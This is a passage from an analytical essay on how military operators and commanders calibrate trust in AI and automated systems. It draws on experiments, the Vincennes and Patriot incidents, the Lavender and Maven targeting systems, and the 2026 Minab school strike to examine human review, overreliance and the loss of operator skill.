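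Some evidence suggests that people weigh failures more heavily than successes. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human–Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2021) treats this as an established pattern and builds it into a model, which the researchers tested on data from 39 people working with simulated drones. In the model, trust also stabilises with experience, so an error after hundreds of successes matters less than an early one. The military literature offers less evidence. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, write that good experience increases trust and bad experience leads to distrust, but they don't measure either effect.

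When trust is already high, a failure is more surprising than a success, so it can change trust more even if people learn from both at the same rate. If someone's trust is 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a success moves it a tenth of the way to 1 while a failure moves it a tenth of the way to 0, then a success adds 0.01 and a failure subtracts 0.09. A big drop in trust after a failure therefore doesn't prove that people learn faster from failures. To show that they do, researchers have to compare successes and failures that were equally surprising.

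The rule also works only if the operator sees outcomes. If she stops using a system after a bad week, she sees none of its later successes, so her trust stays low. Armed forces see few outcomes even when they keep using a system. Balis and O’Neill contrast them with financial firms, where trading frequently shows whether an AI's decisions were good. Armed forces rarely perform their wartime tasks in peacetime, and when they do act, the effects may take a long time to appear and may have several other causes.

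### Pilots directing uncrewed aircraft

The US Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that would fly alongside piloted fighters and carry out orders by themselves. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) tested how the quality of the advice from such aircraft affects the people directing them. Both work for CAE USA, a training and simulation company, which paid for the study.

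Fourteen military pilots, averaging about 1,600 flight hours, and 14 people with little or no flying experience took part in the study. Each participant sat in an F-16 simulator and used a tablet to direct four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. Every mission had five possible targets, some of them decoys. The tablet showed a combined confidence score for each target, and participants were to treat a score above 80 per cent as a recommendation to attack. They could also check the score against the readings from individual aircraft. After each decision, a report showed whether they had been right. They rated their trust from 1 to 5 during the mission, and a prompt blinked if they hadn't entered a rating for 45 seconds.

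Participants flew four missions in varying order. The table lists the missions by the quality of the advice and shows the average trust that the rule above would predict if everyone started each mission at 0.50.

| Mission | Recommendations | Average trust under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | All five right | 0.63 |
| 3 | Three right, then two wrong | 0.51 |
| 1 | Three wrong, then two right | 0.27 |
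| 4 | All five wrong | 0.19 |

The paper's list of conditions and its text describe missions 3 and 4 differently. This account follows the text because only the text matches the results.

Average trust was 3.82 in missions 2 and 3 combined and 2.37 in missions 1 and 4 combined, so people evidently noticed whether the advice was good. Scielzo and Lin also conclude that accuracy at the start of a mission "anchored" trust, because trust did not differ significantly between missions 2 and 3 or between missions 1 and 4.

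The rule doesn't include anchoring, yet it predicts much the same pattern, because an average over a whole mission includes ratings that people gave before the advice changed. The two pairs that didn't differ significantly had the smallest predicted gaps, 0.12 and 0.08, which a study of 28 people could easily miss. Final ratings would be a better test of anchoring. The rule predicts almost equal trust at the end of missions 1 and 3 (0.33 and 0.31), whereas an anchored pilot would still trust the system more at the end of mission 3.

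The study also gives reason to be careful about trust ratings. The ratings people gave during missions had no significant relationship with their performance. Scores from a questionnaire after each mission correlated at 0.41 with correct identification and 0.48 with following recommendations. But good advice raises both trust and performance, so these correlations don't show that trust made anyone perform better.

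Pilots were somewhat more inclined to trust technology in general than the other participants, scoring 3.96 out of 5 against 3.58. They were also about 17 years older on average, so age rather than flying may explain the difference. In Lushenko's survey, however, the older group, the senior officers, was more wary.

### Measuring trust during flight

Asking pilots about their trust interrupts them, and they may not answer candidly. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which used dogfighting to study whether pilots would trust AI in combat, looked for signs of trust in their behaviour. According to Scielzo and Lin, it tracked pilots' eye movements and how they used the interface to the AI.

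In 2021, DARPA was preparing for AI-flown dogfights with flights in a jet trainer. In these early flights, a safety pilot in the front seat carried out the AI's decisions while a pilot in the rear seat worked on a separate battle-management task. Researchers could then compare the time the rear-seat pilot spent on that task with the time spent looking outside to check on the AI.

Glances outside show how much a pilot is checking the AI's flying, which is closer to reliance than to trust. A pilot may look outside out of habit, or stop looking because the other task has become too hard. The measure is more useful if researchers also vary how well the AI flies. Suppose one pilot looks outside 20 per cent of the time however well the AI flies, while another looks outside 10 per cent of the time when it flies well and 40 per cent when it flies badly. Both might give the AI the same trust rating,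 but only the second pilot checks more when the AI flies badly.

Heart rate looks less promising. Scielzo and Lin hoped to use it to detect changes in trust, so that a display could show more information when a pilot trusted the system too much. They lost much of their data to experimenter error and to the simulator's metal shell, which interfered with the wireless sensors. In the remaining data, heart rate differed around the reports that told pilots whether they had been right. The difference was statistically significant but only about 0.07 of a standard deviation, far too small to show what an individual pilot was feeling. Such a report could also change a pilot's heart rate because it was good or bad news, without affecting trust.

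*AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) describes the best-known test of trust in an AI-flown fighter. An AI-controlled F-16 carried Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, at more than 550 miles an hour as it pursued a piloted jet. Kendall said after this single ride that he had seen enough to trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons. The flight gave him good evidence that the AI could manoeuvre, but very little that it could tell which aircraft to shoot at.

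By 2026, Kendall was putting more weight on repetition. He told a roundtable that trust between pilots and uncrewed aircraft would grow through simulations and exercises, according to Air Force Times' *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (2026). "You have to accumulate a basis for trust over time," he said. Simulations can provide hundreds of outcomes with immediate feedback, including failures too dangerous to stage in the air. However, a pilot who trains only on simulated enemies learns how often the system is right against those enemies, and real ones may behave differently.

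### How a collision-avoidance system won pilots over

Fighter pilots have had longer to get used to a system that takes control from them. The Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System to its operational F-16s in 2014. The software continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't acted, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control.

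The system's developers ranked doing no harm first, not getting in the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment at which recovery is still possible. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up by then, so the system rarely takes over from someone who didn't need help.

*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) found from interviews that F-16 pilots generally trusted the system. The system's successes are also easy to recognise. A cockpit video made public in 2016 shows it recovering an F-16 after a student pilot had passed out. Very few pilots will experience such a rescue, but they can all watch the video, and on their own ordinary flights they can see that the system doesn't interfere.

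A targeting model has few of these advantages. The collision system does one narrow job using physics and a map, and engineers can trace why it activated. Nobody disputes whether a diving aircraft was about to hit a mountain. The order of priorities is the part of this history that carries over best. A decision-support system that rarely interrupts people who are already right should lose less trust to false alarms, although it will also catch fewer mistakes.

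### Training people as handlers

Wood proposes that armed forces build familiarity by training people as handlers of AI systems, much as they train dog handlers. A handler would start working with the system while it was still learning, see what data it learned from and what mistakes it made, and try to trick or break it. She would go with it on operations and afterwards help technicians find out what had gone wrong. Officers would give her orders, but she would judge whether it was lawful to use the system in the current conditions and halt a strike if it wasn't. She would also be responsible for what the system did, as a dog handler is for a dog.

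Trying to break the system is probably the most valuable part of this training. In normal use, a system that is right 95 per cent of the time fails about once in every 20 outcomes, and its operator may not notice. In an afternoon of trying to fool it, she could see dozens of failures and the conditions that cause them. That is much closer than normal use to being warned where a model fails, which seems to help people rely on it properly.

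Handlers will find it harder to attend the training of a commercial model, because an armed force that buys one gets it after most of the training is over. The Department of the Air Force's AI strategy (2026) gives priority to proven commercial products where they meet the service's needs and to partnerships with the leading AI laboratories. Handlers might still take part in adapting and testing such a model.

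The analogy may also encourage trust that the system hasn't earned. Wood acknowledges some of this danger. He describes a bomb-disposal soldier who tearfully brought in a damaged robot and asked whether the repair shop could put "Scooby-Doo" back together, and another who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot that was meant to keep people out of danger. Wood suggests pairing each handler with a program that can move between vehicles, so that losing the vehicle wouldn't mean losing the partner. This might stop soldiers from risking their lives for hardware, but it could strengthen their attachment to the program, which they need to be ready to doubt.

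Wood also hopes that shared work will produce trust that goes beyond trust in performance. Dog handlers have some grounds for such trust, since dogs form bonds with people. Wood admits that it is unclear how an AI could be sincere, yet he wants handlers to see the system as a collaborator whether or not it is one. He argues that people who see it as a simple tool may forget how unpredictable it can be. But trainers could tell handlers that the system is unpredictable without asking them to think of it as a collaborator.

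He also points out that a fault in a networked AI can spread across many weapons at once, while a frightened dog makes only its own mistake. A handler may judge her copy of a model correctly until an enemy feeds false data to all the copies.

An armed force could test whether familiarity with a system teaches people about it or only makes them fond of it. It could give handlers and newly trained operators the same 100 situations, ask them to predict where the system would fail, and then run the system. If the handlers trusted the system more but predicted its failures no better, their bond with it would be harmful. Wood calls for empirical research on such teams, and his own argument for handlers rests on analogy rather than a trial.

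### The commander's trust in other people

Most commanders will never use the system themselves, so very little of their trust can come from experience with it. They depend on the staff who use it and on the institutions that bought and tested it. Balis and O'Neill call this transitive trust, meaning that a person trusts a technology because she trusts somebody who vouches for it. They report that British defence staff have high confidence in their current decision-support software partly because it has few users, who either helped to develop it or know the people who did.

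When the French Army introduced machines to pack parachutes, its parachute regiments lost confidence in the packing. Their confidence returned after the army required each machine's supervisor to jump with a randomly chosen parachute that the machine had packed.

One safe jump is almost no evidence of a low failure rate. A machine that packed one parachute in 100 badly would pass this test 99 times out of 100. But the supervisor knew more about the machine than the soldiers did, and because the parachute was chosen at random, he couldn't prepare a good one for himself. His willingness to jump was therefore evidence that he trusted the machine, and the rule gave him a strong reason to fix anything that worried him.

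Staff officers who vouch for a targeting model don't have to stake their own safety on it, but their approval can still be informative if they sometimes reject systems. Suppose 80 per cent of the systems that reach a commander are fit for the task. If an officer approves all of them, the chance that an approved system is fit remains 80 per cent. If she approves 95 per cent of the fit systems and 30 per cent of the unfit ones, that chance rises to about 93 per cent (0.76 ÷ 0.82). A commander can therefore get a better sense of how much her approval means by asking which systems she has rejected and why.

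Balis and O'Neill identify five things that people have to trust: the decision to use AI for a purpose, the data, the processing, the output and the surrounding organisation. They call these multiplicative, so that if trust in one is zero, overall trust is zero. This is right for a commander who believes the enemy has corrupted the data, because good processing can't make up for that. It makes less sense as literal arithmetic, since five scores of 0.9 would multiply to 0.59, and nobody has shown that a commander with high confidence in every part should have so little in the whole.

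Balis and O'Neill expect transitive trust to weaken as AI spreads, because fewer users will know the developers. France already lets some units deal directly with AI suppliers, which should help those units. Other users will have to rely more on formal test evidence and less on knowing the developers. Balis and O'Neill also want commanders to understand AI well enough to challenge it. At a minimum, a commander should know what her staff have checked, and whether several officers who vouch for a system have all relied on the same report.

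A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that units should control their own AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks with little supervision. It also argues that units should qualify these agents on real missions and let commanders develop trust by watching them perform, while humans take responsibility for the risk. This would show commanders outcomes they usually don't see. The approach would suit agents that plan supply runs much better than agents that select targets, because a supply run can fail without anyone dying.

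### The US Air Force's plans for AI agents

The US Air Force has begun to plan the training and permissions that Tucker says its AI agents will need. Its leaders often talk about trust as something to increase, although calibrated trust would mean low trust in some of its machines. In a panel discussion recorded in AFA's *AI Autonomy in the Fight*, for example, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey describes his vision for the next five years as "high trust human machine teams".

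Training is the most developed part of the plans. On 8 May 2026 the US Air Force's senior enlisted leader, Chief Master Sergeant David Wolfe, announced a programme to give every airman a basic understanding of AI, according to Aviation A2Z's *US Air Force Launches AI Training Program for All Airmen* (2026). The strategy, which the Air Force cleared for publication in April, describes several more advanced tiers of training, up to managing AI agents. Its goal is for personnel to be able to "understand, use, monitor, and evaluate" AI applications. RAND, a research organisation that advises the US military, recommends certificates that personnel can accumulate as their skills grow, according to Stassis's *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (2026).

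General lessons about AI are a reasonable start. West Point cadets, who had received some, paid more attention than civilians to how well an adviser had been tested. But an airman who knows how neural networks work still won't know that a particular agent fails to account for cloud when it chooses weapons. To learn that, she needs practice with the agent itself and feedback on its mistakes.

The strategy says later guidance will provide "decision-rights matrices", tables that set out who may decide what. They are meant to keep someone accountable as a system moves from development into use. An operator would also need to know which actions an agent may take alone, which need her approval and when she may switch it off.

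The strategy's aims of rapid, continuous deployment of AI tools and faster software updates could make trust harder to calibrate. Frequent updates limit the familiarity that Wood recommends, because under the update rule an operator would need to see many more outcomes to adjust to each change in an agent's behaviour. The Air Force could reduce this problem by telling operators which tasks an update affected and giving them a short set of practice cases.

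The strategy also seeks an "AI-first" culture in which supervisors write AI skills into job descriptions and performance evaluations. If evaluators reward people for using AI, some will use it even when they doubt it, and usage figures will overstate trust. Evaluators could give the same credit to an airman who rejects a bad recommendation and can show why.

Some suppliers would eventually remove people from each decision. In *‘It’s not science fiction’*, Barrett (2026) reports the views of Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of Epirus, which makes directed-energy anti-drone weapons. Hiatt describes a path on which humans begin in the loop but eventually only start the process and then stand outside it. He calls the trust this requires a matter of "physics fact". Physics can establish that a beam will disable a drone at a given range, but not that the software has chosen a hostile drone,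 which a person in the loop would check.

### Losing the skill to judge

People who no longer do a task may lose the ability to tell whether a machine is doing it well. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which mostly concerned industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job they can and leave operators to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Operators lose skills they seldom use, yet they have to take over in unusual conditions, when they need more skill than normal. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might therefore need the greatest investment in operator training.

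The vehicle-labelling example from the experiments shows why an armed force might not notice the decline. The operator got 800 vehicles in 1,000 right by herself and 900 by always following the better machine. If her own accuracy falls to 60 per cent after two years of following it, the result is still 900, so a commander who looks only at results sees no change. But if jamming cuts off the machine, she gets 600 right instead of 800.

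An operator's trust can rise as she gets worse at noticing a machine's errors. Under the update rule, with the same rates as before, an operator who noticed every error of a machine that is right 90 per cent of the time would settle at a trust of 0.75. If she noticed only half the errors and took the rest for successes, she would settle at 0.86, and if she noticed one in ten, at 0.97. An armed force that saw trust rise after a system entered service might conclude that training had worked, even if operators had only become worse at catching errors.

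Regular practice without the machine is the obvious remedy, and it can be done with little loss of accuracy. If the operator labels one vehicle in ten by herself, she gets about 80 per cent of those right instead of 90, a loss of ten correct labels per 1,000 vehicles. If that practice keeps her own accuracy at 80 per cent rather than 60, it gains more correct labels than it loses once the machine is unavailable for more than about 5 per cent of vehicles. She could also practise on recorded footage for which the answers are known, which would take nothing from operations except her time. This would give her feedback that live operations often don't, and show her commander whether she was keeping her skill. The Air Force strategy calls for fallback mechanisms so that missions can continue when AI systems fail, but its training plans don't mention practising without them.

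Command judgement is harder to protect in this way. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat warn of a loss of varied thinking, but officers may also lose some of their ability to judge plans. No experiment has yet followed officers long enough to measure such a loss. It is plausible, though, because officers learn to judge plans partly by making them and finding out why they fail. If software drafts an officer's plans while she is a captain, she will have had less of that practice by the time she is a general and has to decide whether to overrule the software.

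Staff colleges could have officers write some plans by hand before they see the software's, and then have experienced commanders judge both sets without knowing which was which. Manual practice would take time away from learning to use the software, and an officer who can't use it well will also be at a disadvantage. Manual practice is most justified for decisions an officer would still have to make if the network went down.

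## Checking recommendations at the pace of operations

The soldiers who were wary of machine advice in experiments judged only a handful of cases, whereas a targeting staff at war may have to judge a thousand in a day. Even sceptical staff can question a recommendation only as far as time allows, and someone whose job is to approve strikes may end up approving them without checking anything.

### What a careful review costs

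Suppose a model recommends 1,000 targets in a day. In 20 minutes, an analyst can open the picture behind a label, check its date, look for a newer one and compare the site with a public map. Doing this for every target takes about 333 hours of work, which requires 42 analysts on eight-hour shifts, with 14 working at any time. At 20 seconds per target, one analyst could finish the list in under six hours, but she would only have time to read each label and glance at the picture.

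The list can also grow. The journalist Katrina Manson says that language models raised the number of targets the Maven Smart System could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000, according to GZERO Media. The table gives the review time for both volumes. A desk in the table is a position that someone must staff round the clock.

| Time per target | Hours for 1,000 targets | Desks | Hours for 5,000 targets | Desks |
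|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 333 | 14 | 1,667 | 70 |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 4 | 417 | 18 |
| 1 minute | 17 | 1 | 83 | 4 |
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 | 28 | 2 |

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 recommendations are mistakes, and reviewers find 40 of them when they spend 20 minutes on each recommendation but only five when they spend 20 seconds. The slow review lets ten mistakes through and the fast one 45. A person has approved every strike in both cases, so both reviews satisfy a rule that requires human approval. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that such approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

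Careful review seems to have been feasible in the Iran war. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Reviewing each for 20 minutes would have required five desks staffed around the clock. The pace was sometimes faster. Just Security quotes a sworn Pentagon declaration that US forces used over 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets within 96 hours, which would have required seven desks. These figures leave out targets that reviewers considered and rejected, so the real workload was larger. Still, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer told Congress that Maven has more than 50,000 users (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*), and an organisation of that size could find a few dozen people to check targets.

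The military might have more trouble finding people who can check targeting recommendations well, because a whole profession can lose its skill, just as a single operator can. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, described targeting as a career field that had withered during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation.

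Extra staff can shorten a queue of targets, but they can't give a crew more time when an aircraft may be about to attack. In those cases the enemy sets the deadline, and the crew must finish any checks before then.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) shows that the ship's Aegis system recorded the aircraft's altitude accurately and showed it climbing. But Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. People had to judge that, and he thought the sensors had given them no clear evidence that the aircraft was not an F-14 fighter. The investigation therefore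 supports only part of the account people often give, in which the machine was right and the crew refused to believe it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's summary gives a version of this account, in which Aegis had correctly identified a civilian aircraft.

A separate IFF control unit probably misled them. Flight 655 was answering the ship's IFF queries in Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use. The operator at the separate unit also picked up a single reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s, and he announced an F-14. The unit queried whatever was in a chosen zone, and the zone didn't follow an aircraft unless the operator moved it by hand. He had set it over Bandar Abbas, the shared civilian and military airfield from which Flight 655 had just taken off. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried a reply from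 a military aircraft on the ground, so the Mode II reply may have come from there rather than from Flight 655.

The label fitted what the crew already feared. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday, F-14s had recently moved to Bandar Abbas, and the ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats. The airliner had taken off 27 minutes late and did not answer radio warnings.

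In the last minute or so, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, eventually shouting, although his console showed it climbing. The captain's chief adviser on air threats didn't check the same information on the console directly in front of him, and told the captain as a fact that the aircraft was diving towards the ship. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of the men who had reported the descent. The captain was watching the boats on a large display that couldn't show altitude in real time. The ship had tracked the aircraft for about seven minutes before he decided to fire, but General George Crist, who headed Central Command, estimated that the captain really had less than a minute to decide.

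A psychiatrist and a physiologist whom the investigators consulted suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are sure of what is happening reject data that don't fit. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, wrote that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role", as the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported.

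Senior officers disagreed about how much the missed check mattered. Crist thought the report of a dive might have been pivotal, and he formally censured the adviser for passing it on unverified. Crowe doubted it was decisive, since an aircraft climbing through 13,000 feet nine miles away could still have attacked. He also argued that nobody can double-check every piece of data in battle and that commanders have to rely on their teams. The defense secretary sided with Crowe and withdrew the censure. The military was judging its own people, and Crowe laid the principal blame on Iran, so his verdict on fault deserves some caution. The altitude figures are more reliable because they come from the ship's data tapes.

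This check would have taken only a glance, though Crowe is right that a crew can't check everything. More time would have helped only if someone had thought there was something to check. The adviser trusted his colleagues rather than the machine. Their agreement may have added little evidence, because the investigators couldn't establish that the men who believed there was a dive had reached that view independently.

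Crowe's remedies made checks depend less on someone having doubts. He wanted the large display to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and a named officer to confirm important reports, especially any that changed the crew's understanding of the situation just before firing. The defense secretary announced modified displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

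### Patriot, 2003

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down an American fighter and a British one, killing three aircrew, Fox News reported. Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles in that war, not aircraft, and it could defend itself against missiles that home in on radar. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that the system itself had misclassified one aircraft as a radar-homing missile and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

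The Defense Science Board attributed much of the trouble to a mismatch between the attack Patriot was designed for and the war in which it was used. Designers had made Patriot's operation largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software, because a heavy missile attack would leave no time for anything else. But Iraq launched few missiles. Patriot engaged nine, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

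As with the rare rocket launchers in the earlier example, a low error rate didn't make the alerts reliable. Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. But Patriot fired at only 11 targets, nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of its engagements were against its own side. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same percentage and calls it unacceptable. If Iraq had launched 500 missiles and everything else had stayed the same, the figure would have been two in 502, or 0.4 per cent. The crews' trust was far too high for this war, though it might have been well calibrated for the one the designers had in mind.

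Even a sceptical crew would have had little to check the label against. The IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war. The Defense Science Board says links with other radars were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. Sometimes even its connection to its own headquarters was poor. The Board cautions that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

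Both inquiries recommended giving operators more control. The Army laboratory's team also wanted the Army to reconsider how much expertise a crew needs, according to Armed Forces Journal. Even with the power to veto an engagement, an operator who sees only the machine's label can do little more than guess. The Defense Science Board's plan for safe return corridors, routes along which friendly aircraft fly home, would give her some separate evidence, because an aircraft's position in a corridor doesn't depend on the software's label or on a working IFF set.

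### Lavender in Gaza

In the Gaza war, operators had to check a queue of names. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, published six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. By these accounts, the system marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, and the army knew from a sample that about one in ten was a mistake. One officer said he usually spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure that the person was a man.

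Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and more than 12,000 hours at 20 minutes each. If one name in ten was a mistake, 3,700 people on the list were not militants. Most of them were presumably men with a militant's name, contacts or old telephone, so the 20-second check, which confirmed that the person was a man, would not have caught those mistakes.

The Israeli army disputed this account. It denied using an AI system to identify militants, described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its analysts must examine each target independently to confirm that an attack would be lawful. The army was describing what its rules required, and the officers were describing what they remembered doing, so both accounts could be accurate. The officers were anonymous, and the 20-second figure came from one man, so it is not an average. His approval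 may also have been one of several steps, since somebody still had to find the person, choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians. Neither side has published logs of how long each file stayed open and what the analyst looked at, which would do much to settle the dispute.

Lavender was one of several systems, and a former Israeli chief of staff said that another could generate around 100 targets a day, where the army had previously found about 50 a year, according to Tech Brew. A staff that examined 50 targets a year could spend a week on each. At 100 a day, it would need about 700 times as many people to give each target the same attention. Without them, it would have to spend less time on each.

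### What the Maven Smart System does

Maven is the main American system for this kind of work. The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to spare analysts from watching drone footage for up to 16 hours a day. Image-recognition models searched the footage and alerted an analyst when something of interest appeared. The current system, built by Palantir, still does this but also covers most of the process from finding a target to striking it.

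Maven collects radar signals, satellite and drone pictures, intercepted communications and other data, from more than 179 feeds by Manson's count, and combines them into one map-like picture of the battlefield. Users can ask for a list of targets of a certain kind, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by importance. For each target, Maven suggests which unit is best placed to strike, what weapon to use and from what direction. Users can assign a strike to a target by clicking on the screen. After the strike, the system processes the damage reports and produces a new list within minutes.

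Klare writes that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, was added in late 2024. After Anthropic refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the Pentagon later barred the company and recruited other suppliers, including OpenAI. According to the sworn declaration about the 2,000 targets, a government version of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, contributed to Maven's work.

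Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also said that the time needed to synchronise targeting across Central Command's region had fallen from weeks to hours. He didn't specify which steps take seconds. It would be harmless for software to match a target with a nearby aircraft that fast, but if the seconds include the time for a person to judge whether a building is still a military one, nobody is making that judgment.

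### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab as parents hurried to collect their children. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to two American cruise missiles and reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A group of US senators cited reports of at least 175 dead in a letter that the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) published. They wrote that this toll would make the attack the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991.

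The strongest evidence concerns the data behind the strike. Satellite pictures from 2013 show the school inside the same compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes pictures from 2016 that show a fence between the two and a separate entrance to the school. American records continued to list the building as a military site.

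An analyst recorded the change in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but nobody had linked that tool to the database from which the US military develops its targets, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its entry, and that the pictures in use were seven years old. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people typing in changes. Its replacement is years late, and in 2020 congressional auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

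Lack of time seems to have played a part even before the strikes began. The New Arab, citing CNN, reports that analysts couldn't update all the target information beforehand. This complicates the calculation based on 1,000 targets a day, because a force that chooses when to start a war can check its opening list in the preceding weeks. US doctrine also has an optional step, called target vetting, in which staff check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

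Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that by using outdated intelligence, the military failed to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require. The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The age of the data strengthens the case against the military on either view, because the fence had been visible from space for about ten years.

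### What the unpublished inquiry reportedly found

The Pentagon's own findings are known only through leaks. Independent investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April 2026, and an official told CNN that publication had stalled because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, according to KEYT. The Pentagon had published nothing by late October, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections.

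Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation, which relied on people involved in the internal review and is summarised by EconoTimes, contains the most direct evidence about AI. The targets Maven recommended for attack on the first day included the school's site, which was still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The system had cut the time needed to draw up proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about their role.

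Bloomberg's sources were close to the evidence, but they were anonymous, and nobody outside the Pentagon can check the basis for the inquiry's view. "Too much confidence" could mean that officers approved the list without reading it, or that they read it carefully but assumed someone else had verified the labels. An armed force would address the first problem by giving reviewers more time, and the second by making a named person responsible for checking the data.

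The missing specialists may matter as much as the software. Their job was to ask who was in and around a building, and that question would have exposed the error. If the Pentagon had kept them in the process, someone with a reason to doubt Maven's recommendation might have seen it.

### Whether AI chose the target

Officials at first played down AI's role. In March they told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and they blamed "human error in wartime". Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported the same view from former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* added that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.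 In October, retired General David Petraeus said he believed a person had made the final decision, but he offered no findings from the inquiry.

Klare, writing in May, considered AI's role unclear, but he describes a preliminary Central Command assessment in which the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Press accounts differ on how the building was recorded. One source told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was listed as a factory and was an approved target. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area and wasn't sure whether officials had mistaken the school for it.

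Much of the disagreement comes from the word "chose". On Bloomberg's account, people created the false record and failed to correct it, software put the site on a list of recommendations, and people approved the strike. That account partly supports both those who blame human error and those who blame AI for recommending a school. Pentagon officials can also truthfully say that Maven doesn't select targets by itself, even if officers accept nearly everything it suggests.

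It is harder to tell whether the school would have survived without Maven. Planners working by hand would have used the same database and could have made the same mistake. In Afghanistan, American forces killed at least 42 people in a 2015 strike on a medical facility and ten civilians in a 2021 strike after misidentifying them, according to Lawfare. Both strikes came before the Pentagon added language models to Maven. But if drawing up a list takes hours, someone may look at each site long enough to notice a playground. Cutting the work to minutes removes that chance unless the force adds another check. The inquiry may have evidence on this, such as how long anyone spent on the Minab entry, which is a good reason to publish its findings.

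### How a polished display hides old data

The false label at Minab was an ordinary database entry that anyone with access could have read. The disaster did not require an opaque neural network. A perfect explanation of Maven's ranking would probably have made the error more convincing, because a Revolutionary Guard facility is a sensible entry on a list of military targets.

Stanley told Congress that before Maven, analysts switched between eight disconnected screens. That setup isn't worth bringing back, but it had an accidental advantage. An analyst who found a building in one system and had to look for its picture in another could see that the two came from different sources and had different dates. A single display removes that work but also hides those differences, so a symbol based on a seven-year-old picture can look the same as one based on this morning's drone flight.

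Good performance elsewhere in the system makes this worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Maven locates a building correctly 99 per cent of the time, picks a suitable weapon 98 per cent of the time and places friendly units correctly 99 per cent of the time, but its record of the building's current use is right only 90 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, all four are right in about 86 per cent of cases. Officers soon find out when a missile misses or a unit isn't where the screen showed it, but they may never learn what was inside a building, so the system appears to them to be right about 96 per cent of the time. Their trust is justified for the tasks Maven does well, but they extend it to the building's label, which Maven only copied.

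Damage reports can reinforce the mistake. If a report records only whether the missile hit the intended building, the strike on the school counts as a success.

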